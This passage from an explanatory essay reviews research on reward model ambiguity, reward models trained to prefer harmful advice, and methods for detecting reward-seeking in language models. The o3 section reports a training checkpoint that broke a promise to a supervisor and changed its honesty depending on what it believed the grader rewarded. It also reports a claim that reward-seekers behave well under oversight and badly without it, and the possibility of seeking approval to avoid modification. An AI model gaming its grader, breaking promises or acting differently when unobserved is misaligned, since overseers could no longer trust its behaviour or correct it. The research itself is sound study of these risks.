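Language models offer a closer test of whether the learned reward is ambiguous. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023) showed that reward models that performed similarly on familiar data could score a policy's outputs very differently. These differences carried over to the language models trained with them. They depended heavily on the random seed used to pretrain the reward model, an arbitrary number unrelated to human preferences.

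Even mild optimisation brings out such disagreements. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose a reward model judges 99 per cent of answers correctly but rates the other 1 per cent, which are bad, above all the rest. If the language model writes one answer, the user gets a bad one 1 per cent of the time. If it writes 100, the user gets a bad one 63 per cent of the time, so a low average error can lead to high regret, as with the forest track.

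Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models can help, but they do not present this as a complete solution. An ensemble is useful only where its members disagree. If three reward models score an answer 9, 8 and 1, a cautious developer can use the lowest score and reject the answer, but the developer gets no warning if all three wrongly score it 9.

These reward models were ambiguous given the data they had, but unlimited data would probably remove the ambiguity. Under the usual noisy-choice model, enough comparisons determine the difference in score between any two answers to a prompt. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible answer some probability, so comparisons of its outputs would eventually cover them all, though no company could collect that many. Eisenstein and colleagues' result therefore does not confirm the theorems about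 partial identifiability. It does support their practical implication that optimising a learned reward can lead a system towards outputs on which there is little data.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also attribute such failures to limited data. A reward model trained on limited preference data can only approximate what people value, and its errors grow as the policy changes while the reward model stays the same. They let the reward model draw on the policy's internal activity and updated the reward model throughout training. This raised the policy's win rate on a chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent compared with the same algorithm without the updates. The method used no extra human labels, so the gain did not come from new judgements that ruled out rival rewards. At least part of the original error must therefore have had a cause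 other than limited data, such as how the reward model used the information it already had.

### When the labels are wrong

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, October 2026) shows how far the effects of a narrow set of false labels can spread. Puri and Prakash further trained two openly available reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, either medicine or finance. Each pair contained one sound answer and one plausible but harmful answer, and the labels favoured the harmful one. As a control, they trained another copy on pairs of sound medical answers, with labels that favoured the politer one. The table shows how often one of the reward models then scored the harmful answer higher on new pairs written by a different language model.

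| Type of advice | Original | Trained to prefer politeness | Trained to prefer harmful medical advice | Trained to prefer harmful financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Financial | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Home safety | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| All eight fields tested | 0% | 10% | 88% | 98% |

The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On these, the reward models preferred the harmful answer in 17 per cent of pairs after the medical training and 37 per cent after the financial training. Training on the same pairs also had less effect on the language models from which the reward models had been built. Afterwards, these language models preferred harmful answers in 30 to 71 per cent of cases, although they had started at over 20 per cent rather than zero.

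Ambiguity plays some part in this result. The 1,000 medical pairs fit both a reward that favours harm only in medicine and one that favours harm everywhere, and training led to something much closer to the second. Puri and Prakash cite related work on language models by Soligo and colleagues, who found that training can reach a narrow solution under an added constraint, but that the broad solution fits the data better for a change of the same size to the network. Here again, inductive bias determines which of the rules that fit the labels is learned.

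But the main cause is label error. Every reward that fits the medical pairs is wrong about medicine, so a designer who resolved the ambiguity perfectly would still have a harmful reward model. Collecting more pairs with inverted labels would not help either. The control also shows that narrow training has side effects even without harmful labels. Teaching the reward model to prefer polite answers reduced its average margin in favour of sound advice from 37 points to 3.

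The study matters to the dispute mainly because a standard test did not reveal which reward models preferred harmful advice. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the original scored 83.8 and the two harmful versions scored 78.5 and 79.0. The other unmodified reward model scored 77.9, so someone choosing between it and either harmful version by overall score would have picked the one that usually prefers harmful advice. Similar benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that two reward models would lead a policy to similar behaviour.

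### Following the developers or following the grader

A policy's reward in training is whatever score the grader gives, which creates an ambiguity in the acquired goal that is harder to remove than the one about the coin. The policy may have learned to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. Suppose a reward-seeking policy predicts the grader correctly. When the grader's scores match the developers' intentions, it behaves the same way as a policy with the intended goal and gets the same score. When they don't match, it scores higher. Further graded training can therefore favour reward-seeking, but it cannot favour the intended goal unless the reward-seeking policy misjudges the grader or has some other disadvantage.

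Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two possibilities by changing a model's beliefs about the grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts describing a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If f is a style, their measure is

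share of code in style f when the grader prefers f − share when the users prefer f.

A large positive difference means that the model follows the grader. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preferences. Models sometimes inferred that the others must want the same thing, so the researchers could not tell whom a model was trying to please. Giving the parties conflicting preferences removed this problem. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

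To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, since the unmodified model already favoured the grader.

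They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users, leadership or a fictional EU law grew from the early stages to the late ones. Its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little.

Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could not finish its task without the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

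| Stage of o3's training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it saw any documents. It became far more honest when it learned from the documents that the grader rewards honesty, although the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. An evaluator who saw only the 9 per cent figure might conclude that the model valued keeping promises. A test in which the model had a reason to falsify regulatory reports gave similar results.

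These results are the best evidence here that training can leave open which goal a policy acquires, and that the difference can matter. They do not show that people's preferences leave a reward ambiguous, because the experiments vary what the model believes about the grader, not what people want. The results come from unfinished versions of one model and do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase during training was small and uncertain.

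*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, reports applying the o3 study's method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The tendency to follow the grader did not appear. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so this does not show that the original result was wrong. It still counts against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking. But two days later, Alexander Meinke, one of the researchers behind the o3 study, wrote in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, and that competent reward-seekers behave well under oversight but badly when they expect graders to be absent or imperfect.

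A clear positive result can rule out obedience to users or developers, but it leaves open several goals that could lead to different behavior later. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure cannot distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that does so to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. The two would behave alike as long as approval was useful. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

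### Which traits spread during training

Reward-seeking is one of many traits that training might strengthen without anyone intending it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with a formula that biologists use for natural selection, the Price equation. Let s measure how strongly an output shows a trait, and let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that can be read off the output itself,

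change in the average of s = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose a fifth of a model's outputs flatter the user. If a training step makes those outputs 20 per cent more likely on average and all others 5 per cent less likely, the share of flattering outputs rises from 20 to 24 per cent. The reward need not mention flattery. It is enough that flattering outputs happen to score well.

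In their main experiment, a small language model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint from another person. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The training data did distinguish following hints from answering correctly. When hints are right half the time, a model that copies them earns half the available reward, while one that does the sums earns all of it. Copying still beats guessing, which earns a quarter of the reward when there are four options. The model probably learned to copy because this was easier than arithmetic, so inductive bias and limited ability explain the result better than ambiguity does.

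In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a model goes through 1,000 rounds of training spread across 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps on only one kind gets about 100 rounds of reinforcement. With 1,000 kinds, it gets about one. A strategy that works on every task can get up to 1,000 in both cases. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate however rare it is at first, if training is varied enough.

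This complicates the lesson of CoinRun, where variety helped because it penalised a narrow habit. Like reward-seeking, doing what the developers intend works in every environment, as long as the grader rewards it. More variety weakens habits such as running right, but the count above gives no reason to expect it to favour the intended goal over reward-seeking. If graders make mistakes in some environments, more variety may favour reward-seeking instead. The o3 results are consistent with this account but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of one run and did not vary the range of tasks.

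Without a control for the general effects of further training, a researcher could mistake those effects for a choice between goals that the training data had left open. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that training a model to show one trait changes others in ways that are structured but hard to predict. When the researchers trained models without targeting any trait, the resulting drift alone predicted the side effects of supervised training fairly well, with a correlation of 0.58. Much of the change therefore had nothing to do with the trait being taught.

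### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments isolates ambiguity in the learned reward of a language model. A direct test could start from a scoring rule that the researchers know, use it to generate noisy comparisons, and proceed as follows:

1. Train many reward models from different random starting points, on larger and larger sets of comparisons.
2. Optimise a policy against each one.
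3. Measure how much the reward models disagree about the outputs of those policies.

Because the scoring rule is known, label error could not explain the results. If the disagreement shrank towards zero as the data grew, limited data would be the cause. If it levelled off above zero, the researchers would have to check how well each reward model fits the comparisons. If a reward model fits worse than the known rule, the cause is its inductive bias or poor training. The reward is partially identifiable only if very different reward models fit as well as the known rule, however many comparisons they are trained on. No such test of a current language model appears to have been published.

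The theorems suggest that lasting disagreement is most likely when an agent learns from demonstrations and the probabilities of an action's outcomes then change. For example, programmers' choices in one software environment may not show which commands are worth the risk in another, where the same commands fail more often.
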